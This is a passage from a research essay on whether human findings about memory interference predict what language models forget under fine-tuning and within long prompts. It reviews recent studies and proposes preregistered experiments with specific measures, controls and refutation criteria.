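The advantage doesn't depend on the learning method itself. When the researchers worked out the closest set of correct labels for the digits and used it for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own answers, not on whether training penalised wrong ones. The model forgot about as little under reinforcement learning without these penalties as it did under the full method. A method that penalised wrong answers taken from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

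One prediction therefore can't cover all post-training. Preference training on a fixed set of other people's answers may well do as much harm as supervised fine-tuning, but it should do less if the model trains on its own answers with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kaplan and colleagues point out that self-distillation, their best protection for real cities, is closely related to that kind of penalty.

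None of these tasks was designed to teach arbitrary new facts, which is what caused the damage in the experiments with invented cities. Facts are harder than skills to teach by reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce the right answer by chance before a reward can strengthen it. The same limit should protect some target beliefs when a badly designed reward favors a falsehood. If the model gives the falsehood a probability of 12%, it will produce it for the reward to strengthen about once in eight attempts. At 0.25%, that becomes once in 400. The plausibility of the falsehood may therefore matter even more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, but this is a deduction that nobody seems to have tested.

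The invented cities also show that $D$ can't fully explain the damage. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned the city-like names and the random identifiers equally well, so its answers to the new questions should have moved about equally far. Yet learning the names did roughly five times as much damage to its beliefs about real cities. $D$ reflects how much the new answers change, but not how much the keys overlap. It may therefore be useful for comparing training methods on one task but poor at predicting which beliefs will be distorted.

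Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger distance harms older knowledge, and they don't know whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

### Interference inside a prompt

Models also confuse items within a single prompt, where they tend to report earlier material instead of later material. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value in each category. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and many models were close to zero at 400 updates per category. Until the load became very heavy, their errors were mostly earlier values from the right category.

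Telling a model to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Adding a fake exchange in which the model appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier stream helped much more. With the fake exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it did at 30 to 45 without it.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used a similar stream but asked for either the first value or the latest one. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models scored better overall on the first value. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size didn't significantly predict how well models recalled the latest ones.

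Part of the difference may come from the task's layout. The stream appears to open with all 46 first values in one block, while the latest values are scattered among shuffled updates, so the first values could be easier to find. Wang and Sun found that layout had a large effect on accuracy. When they put all the updates to one category together, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

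Some of the most striking scores also look doubtful. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, out of a possible 188. The score is the area under the accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale. A model that gets everything right with three values per category, and nothing right with ten or more, scores:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times (\log_{10} 11 - \log_{10} 4) = 22.0$$

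It would be strange for o1 to fail completely at ten values because of interference. It seems at least as likely that o1 didn't finish its answer or didn't follow the format, and Wang and Sun report that some reasoning models reached the output limit in their version of the task. Removing o1 wouldn't change the overall direction, which every other model shares.

Chattaraj and Raj call their result the reverse of the usual human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning. That pattern appears in some experiments that test people soon after they learn two lists, but it doesn't hold in general. In Underwood's 1948 experiment, the difference had disappeared after two days. Underwood's 1957 paper, which Chattaraj and Raj cite in support, is best known for the opposite emphasis. Comparing many studies, Underwood found that people remembered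 much less of a list after a day if they had learned many lists before it, and concluded that most everyday interference probably comes from earlier learning.

More recent reviewers don't support a simple rule either. Bäuml thinks proactive interference may be the most common form, while Wixted (2004) says researchers now typically allow that both proactive and retroactive interference may matter. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that the answer depends on the procedure. Theirs uses up to 299 earlier values for each category, which is closer to Underwood's many lists than to an experiment with two. After that much interference, people might also do badly on the latest value.

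Results from prompts that repeatedly update a value are weak evidence about fine-tuning. All the values remain in the prompt word for word, and the model has trouble selecting the right one. Deleting the earlier updates removes the problem. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and the model can no longer consult the old text. The direction is usually different too. The prompt results suggest that a model's earliest beliefs should be the hardest to displace, but in the experiment with false capitals, the most recent training prevailed both times.

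Slocum and colleagues implanted the same false facts in a model either by training it on documents or by giving it a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Both methods led the model to use the false facts in practical tasks. But when the researchers told the model to answer from first principles, the beliefs from the prompt weakened substantially, while most of those from training survived.

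For the same reason, the verdict on facts per subject is "untested", since Cao et al. and Roberts et al. tested recall only from a prompt.

### Does the analogy need a shared mechanism?

One view is that human findings can carry over to models as long as the two behave similarly. Psychologists spent decades finding out which conditions make memory fail, and anyone can test those conditions on a model without knowing how either system works. Wang and Sun defend their approach partly on these grounds, since an experiment borrowed from psychology can isolate a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss. For example, Osgood combined the effects of cues and responses into the similarity prediction long before anyone wrote down an associative memory for a language model, and it still predicts the direction of the effect correctly.

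The opposing view is that even if a model resembles people in one experiment, there is no reason to expect the same in the next. Cao and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether a model's human-like pattern fits an existing theory of memory. In their experiment, the model's errors resembled people's, but the pattern behind them did not fit ACT-R's account of memory.

Psychologists don't agree on the mechanism of human forgetting, so anyone who required a shared mechanism before making predictions about models could not yet make any. According to Wixted, contrary evidence had discredited classical interference theory more than 30 years before he wrote, and no new theory had replaced it.

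The seven cases suggest that the human findings carry over only in part. The predictions that held up best concern what happens when old and new facts depend on the same connections, a difficulty that people and networks plausibly share. The predictions that did worse tend to involve something people do with a claim, such as noticing that it is absurd. This division comes from looking at the results first, so it is neater than the evidence justifies.

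A finding from outside the seven cases gives a slightly fairer test of whether similar behaviour is enough for human findings to carry over. MacLeod describes experiments in which people practise recalling some members of a category, such as certain fruits, and then find it harder to recall the others. If similar behaviour were enough, training a model on some of the facts it knows should harm its other facts of the same type. But when Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on facts it already knew, its accuracy on the rest stayed at about 96%. The update rule explains this, since training on a fact the model already knows hardly changes the weights. The comparison is loose, because the fruits all share one cue and the model's questions were about different subjects. Still, the human finding alone would have led someone to predict a loss of accuracy that the update rule gives no reason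 to expect.

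## Experiments that would test the predictions

The two rankings combine results from different models, datasets and training methods, but one experiment could test most of the bystander ranking in a single model. It could also check whether similarity predicts which facts a model loses, both within one training set and between training sets.

### The main experiment

The seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 would be a suitable model. Its developers published its training text, so researchers can count how often each fact appears in it.

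The researchers would start with 6,000 facts that the model gets right every time under the sorting method from the invented-city experiments. These would be the countries of 2,000 towns, the home countries of 2,000 companies, and the original languages of 2,000 books and films. Kaplan and colleagues found 8,000 such facts for a model about a fifth of the size, so finding 6,000 should be possible. Facts whose answer appears in the question are no use, because the model can copy the answer. Palit and colleagues could test only 422 of their 1,106 known facts for that reason.

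The new data would place 5,000 invented towns, with names blended from real ones, in randomly chosen countries. Half of the runs would draw from one half of the world's countries, and the other runs from the remaining half. For each old question whose answer is a country, that answer would then appear in the new data in some runs but not in others, so the same fact can be compared across the two sets of runs. For 200 of the real towns, the data would also include a claim about something other than the country, such as the year of a flood. For another 200, it would give the correct country. This design covers every position in the bystander ranking except beliefs that depend on who seems to be speaking, which need a different kind of text.

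The researchers would first train the model for one pass on other facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format. Otherwise, learning the format later could raise its accuracy and hide part of the loss. They would save the resulting model and use it to record five numbers for each old fact.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Key overlap | Read the model's representation at the last token of the subject's name, subtract the average over all names, and compare it with those of the new towns |
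| Margin | Subtract the best wrong answer's score from the right answer's, averaged over ten phrasings |
| Fan | Count the facts about the subject in a public database that the model answers correctly |
| Pretraining frequency | Count the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer |
| Answer overlap | Calculate the share of new facts that have the same answer |

Counting only mentions of the subject is probably not enough. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught a model the codes of medical terms, it learned a term-code pair faster if the code was common in biomedical articles, but the frequency of the term made no significant difference.

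Within one training set, the forgetting rule reduces to typical overlap and margin, so each fact's predicted risk is:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{m_h}\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\tilde k_j^{\top}\tilde k_h\big)^2}$$

Here $m_h$ is the margin of old fact $h$, $M$ is the number of new towns, and $\tilde k$ is a key with the average subtracted and the result scaled to length one. Before any further training, the researchers would post the predicted order of all 6,000 facts in a public registry, with the code that produced it.

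### Controls and refutations

Three other training sets would show what caused any loss. One gives the invented towns random identifiers for names, one contains only facts the model already knows, and one is neutral text of the same length that mentions none of the test subjects. The researchers would do twelve training runs on each of the four sets, with new names and a new order each time. They would also record how much the weights and the model's answers changed in each run, since a training set may do more harm only because it changes the model more.

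A single test at the end could mislead, because old facts can disappear and come back. The researchers should test when the model has learned 10%, 50% and 95% of the new facts, and again after ten times as many steps as it took to reach 95%. They should test the controls without new facts at the same step counts.

The researchers should use ten phrasings to predict the loss and ten others to measure it, so that regression to the mean doesn't make large margins look fragile. They should also check how predictable the losses are by correlating the average losses in two groups of six runs. If that correlation is 0.64, even a perfect forecast could correlate with either group at no more than $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$.

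The main test should use only the real towns that are absent from the training data. Across all 6,000 facts, overlap could appear to predict loss just because towns as a group show more loss than films. With 1,600 towns, the 95% confidence interval for a weak correlation extends about 0.05 either way.

| Measure | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Key overlap | Margins fall further for towns with more overlap | The whole confidence interval for the correlation lies below 0.1 |
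| Margin | Facts with large margins survive better | The top third of facts turn wrong as often as the bottom third |
| Fan | It makes no difference to facts with the same margin and overlap | The correlation with loss is clearly above 0.1 or below −0.1 |
| Pretraining frequency | It protects a fact only by raising its margin | It still predicts wrong answers among facts with the same margin and overlap |
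| Answer overlap | Early in training, a fact survives better when new facts share its answer | The same facts do equally well in both sets of runs |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the researchers have to fix them in advance. For the ranking of groups, they could count a predicted order as refuted if two groups come out in the reverse order in at least ten of the twelve runs. If the groups were equal, that would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

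Random identifiers test the similarity account as a whole. If they did as much harm as blended names at the same number of facts, the account would fail, regardless of any correlation within the towns.

### Fan at constant overlap

To separate the effect of fan (the number of facts learned about a person) from that of key overlap, researchers could teach a model two facts about each of 200 invented people and sixteen about each of 200 others, with names chosen at random. They would then train the model on four new facts about everyone and test it on the old ones, comparing only people whose old facts had the same margins before the second training and whose names overlap equally with the new data.

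In ACT-R, going from two facts to six lowers the strength of an association by $\ln 3 = 1.10$, while going from sixteen to twenty lowers it by only $\ln 1.25 = 0.22$.

| Account | Loss of the old facts | False claims that mix up familiar names and details |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | About five times greater with two facts | No clear prediction |
| Key overlap | Equal | No clear prediction |
| Global matching | Little in either group | The model accepts more of them with sixteen facts |

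Equal losses would count against ACT-R's logarithm, but they wouldn't rule out every theory in which facts compete, because Lewis and Anderson's older formula also predicts them.

### The modified choice test for a model

McCloskey and Zaragoza asked people to choose between the original item and a new one, leaving out the suggested item. The equivalent test for a model is the ratio of its probabilities for the correct answer and a wrong answer absent from the training documents. Researchers would take 500 known facts and pick two equally plausible wrong answers for each. Training documents would assert one wrong answer and never mention the other. The two would swap roles in half of the runs, because an unmentioned answer that resembles the asserted one could also become more probable. For another 500 facts, the documents would discuss the subject without stating any answer, like the vague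 descriptions in eyewitness experiments.

| Account | True against trained answer | True against untouched answer | Facts that no document contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Falls | Stays the same | Unharmed |
| Unlearning | Falls | Falls | Unharmed |
| Suppression of all the old answers | Falls | Stays the same | Also become inaccessible |

The last row applies only if the trained answers come from a group that excludes the true and untouched answers. The result is unlikely to match any row exactly, because ordinary training should, from the start, weaken a probable answer, such as the true one, somewhat more than an untouched one. The useful measurement is how much of the fall in the true answer's lead over the trained answer also appears in its lead over the untouched answer.

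### Plausible falsehoods and firm beliefs

Slocum and colleagues' classes of false fact did not separate the strength of the true belief from the plausibility of the falsehood. Researchers can separate the two by choosing beliefs according to the probabilities the model assigns to the true and false answers before training.

| | Falsehood at 0.9% | Falsehood at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Truth at 90% | Margin of 4.6 | Margin of 5.7 |
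| Truth at 30% | Margin of 3.5 | Margin of 4.6 |

The firm belief with the more plausible falsehood and the weak belief with the less plausible one both have a margin of 4.6, because in each case the truth is 100 times as probable as the falsehood. The main accounts differ in their predictions for these two cells. The experiment should measure how many documents it takes for the model to use the falsehood in half of the test tasks, which avoids giving credit for answers the model already favored.

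| What decides the outcome | The falsehood that needs fewer documents |
|---|---|
| Strength of the true belief | The less plausible one, against the weak belief |
| Plausibility of the falsehood | The more plausible one, against the firm belief |
| Margin between the two | Neither |
| Support from other beliefs | Whichever contradicts fewer other things the model knows |

To test the last row, the researchers would need pairs of falsehoods with equal probabilities, only one of which would require many other beliefs to change. Such pairs may be hard to find. If a model's probabilities already reflect how well a claim fits with the model's other beliefs, falsehoods that would require many changes will usually have lower probabilities, and the test might have to rely on a few dozen beliefs.

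### Mixed or in blocks

For this test, the model would train on 5,000 invented towns and 5,000 facts it already knows. Runs would differ only in the order of the examples, with the same number of steps and the same constant learning rate. The most informative facts to test are known ones that appear in neither set, because direct practice can't explain how well the model remembers them.

| Account | New facts last | Mixed | Known facts last |
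|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total training matters | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Blocks of new facts erase old ones | Low | High | Low |
| Blocks of new facts hide old ones | Low | High | High |

The two lower rows differ when the known facts come last. If learning the new towns had only hidden the old answers, practice on some known facts should bring back the others, but if it had erased the old answers, only the practised facts would return.

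*Forgetting in Language Models* reports that mixing in old text works better when training penalises changes in the model's probabilities on that text than when it trains the model to predict that text again. A fourth schedule could add this penalty to the mixed data. A further gain would suggest that mixing in old text helps by preserving the model's existing answers.

### Lost access or erasure

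Palit and colleagues trace the distinction between stored and accessible memories to a 1966 paper by Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone. In a model, no single test can show whether storage or access has failed.

A wrong answer is the weakest evidence that fine-tuning has distorted a belief, because it can also reflect a bias or a change of format. The likelihood the model assigns to a statement is a more sensitive measure, but it can rise just because the model has seen many similar sentences. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the likelihood of only one true statement per fact. A better measure compares that likelihood with the likelihood of the same sentence containing a wrong answer, which cancels most of the effects common to both sentences.

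If a changed prompt brings back the right answer without giving it away, that is strong evidence of lost access. To check that the prompts don't give answers away, researchers should try them on facts the model never knew. If every prompt fails, the researchers may not have found the right one, or the model may have become worse at answering questions in general. O'Neill and colleagues tested for general damage by putting unfamiliar invented facts in the prompt and asking questions that required using them. After twenty rounds of training on other facts, accuracy had fallen from 83% to 74%, even though the prompt contained all the information the model needed.

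Fast relearning can also mislead, because Hetherington and Seidenberg's small network at first relearned forgotten sums no faster than it learned new ones. Researchers could split the lost facts into three groups, then retrain the model on the true answers for the first, on equally improbable false answers for the second, and not at all on the third. If the model learns the true answers faster than the false ones, some trace of the true ones survived. Any improvement on the third group couldn't come from relearning, because the model wasn't retrained on those facts.

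Some evidence suggests that relearning speed tracks how much of the earlier learning remains. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French, then continued with English only. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. The model recovered immediately when they reintroduced French soon afterwards, but it relearned the language much less well once its internal representations of French had begun to decay.

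Their experiments with an artificial grammar suggest that changing the learning rate could help distinguish suppression from decay. The number of steps until a behaviour disappeared was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the number until the representations decayed was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. They explain the first by a steady push in one direction and the second by random changes that accumulate. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take three times as many steps and decay nine times as many. Nobody appears to have tried this with individual facts, where similar names could also cause lasting damage through a steady push.

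| True answer's likelihood, against a wrong one | Changed prompts | Relearning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than for facts never known | Some succeed | Faster than for false answers | Lost access |
| Higher than for facts never known | All fail | Faster than for false answers | A weakened trace |
| The same as for facts never known | All fail | No faster | Erasure, as far as these tests can tell |

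### The same facts for people

A parallel experiment with people would show whether new learning distorts the same facts in people as in models. Few adults would forget the location of a real city such as Milan during a short experiment, so participants would first have to learn the facts that might later be distorted. On the first day, 192 people would learn the countries of 40 invented towns until they got every one right. On the second day, one group would learn the countries of 40 more towns with similar names, another would learn 40 with dissimilar names, and a third would do an unrelated task. Everyone would then take a test on the first 40. With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

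Following Holton and colleagues' method, each of the 192 copies of the language model would see the same towns as one participant, in the same order and the same number of times, and answer the same questions at the end. If the first-day towns came from a pool of 200, the participants as a group would give about 13 answers per name, and so would the models. That is enough to check roughly whether people and models forget the same names.

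Other conditions would be harder to match. People can't easily learn names like "Loc_fcfb46ee", so the people and the model would both need to be given dissimilar names that people can pronounce. Two names can look alike to a person but not to a model, so the researchers would collect similarity ratings from other people and compare them with the key overlaps. People also sleep between sessions, remember the sessions themselves and may guess the purpose of the study, while the model does none of this during training. The amount of practice can't really be matched either, because one presentation may be enough for a person but have almost no effect on a model trained at a low learning rate.

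For these reasons, comparing the percentages forgotten would reveal little. It would be better to test whether similar names do more harm than dissimilar ones in both people and models, and whether similarity affects the same names in both. Measuring people's response times would also help, because they are the nearest human equivalent of a model's shrinking margin.

### Forecasts without psychology

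Researchers can also predict forgetting from records of what models forgot before. Jin and Ren (2024) introduced this problem for language models in *What Will My Model Forget?* They corrected one wrong answer at a time in the small models BART0 and FLAN-T5, and tried to forecast which previously correct answers would become wrong.

In one of their examples, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations changed its answer on whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. "Duplicates" had scored only 0.07 higher than "not". The correction lowered the score for "duplicates" by 0.40 and the score for "not" by 0.26, which reversed their order. No psychological theory of similarity would have paired these two items, though the tiny margin shows that the old answer was fragile.

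The table gives F1 scores for three of their forecasts. F1 combines the share of forecast losses that happened with the share of actual losses that the forecast included. A perfect score is 100.

| Forecast based on | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5, last layer trained | FLAN-T5, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model lost each answer before | 63 | 56 | 60 | 48 |
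| Overlap of the original representations | 70 | 43 | 68 | 13 |
| A learned measure of similarity, plus past losses | 79 | 67 | 68 | 52 |

The method in the middle row is close to the key-overlap idea, because it passes on each change in the scores in proportion to how similar two examples are in the untrained model. It worked well when only the last layer changed, where the calculation is nearly exact. When every weight could change, it did worse than a forecast that ignored the new example. This is a serious warning for the main experiment. That experiment measures overlap between names rather than whole questions and answers, and its thousands of new facts may average out errors that matter for a single correction, but neither difference guarantees a better result.

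These forecasts helped reduce forgetting. After a series of corrections, BART0 had lost 9.3% of its earlier right answers without replay and 5.8% with random replay. Replaying the answers that the best forecast flagged as at risk reduced the loss to 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for replaying the ones that the corrections actually made it forget.

In their later work on low-rank associations, published in 2025, Jin and Ren dropped similarity and treated forgetting like film recommendations. They estimated the loss $z_{ij}$ of passage $j$ after training on task $i$ from a few numbers for each:

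$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}$$

With $r = 3$, this explained at least 69% of the variation across 85 tasks in the first OLMo models. For a new task, they measured the losses on only 30 old passages and estimated the rest from earlier tasks. In an instruction-tuned OLMo model, this predicted which previously right answers would turn wrong with an F1 of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing.

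A simpler forecast scored 56 by adding one number for how fragile an old example was to one for how destructive the new task was, with no term for the particular pairing. On kinds of task outside the training records, it scored 44 and the more complex method scored 43. There was therefore little left for similarity to explain in those data. There may be more left for it to explain in newer models, since three numbers per passage explained over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in OLMo 2.

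To compare the approaches fairly, researchers could fine-tune the main experiment's model on 50 small datasets, such as invented people, product facts and ordinary conversations. They would use 40 of them as the record of past forgetting and predict how much the model forgets after training on each of the other ten. The psychological measures already have the advantage of needing only the new data and the model before fine-tuning, while the statistical method needs dozens of earlier runs and 30 measurements after the new training has begun.

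The psychological measures would improve on the statistics if adding them to the record made the forecasts for the ten remaining datasets more accurate. They could also help explain the fragility numbers, which show which facts a model tends to lose but not why. The researchers could check whether margin, frequency and fan account for these numbers. Key overlap and answer overlap should account for what remains, because they depend on how old and new facts are paired.

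Margin and key overlap need to be separated from the other factors in that comparison, because both follow from the mathematics of shared weights and could have been proposed without any memory research. Psychology's more distinctive contributions are the fan, the separate roles of similar cues and similar answers, and the plausibility of a falsehood. If only margin improved the forecasts, it would be hard to credit memory research with much of the improvement.
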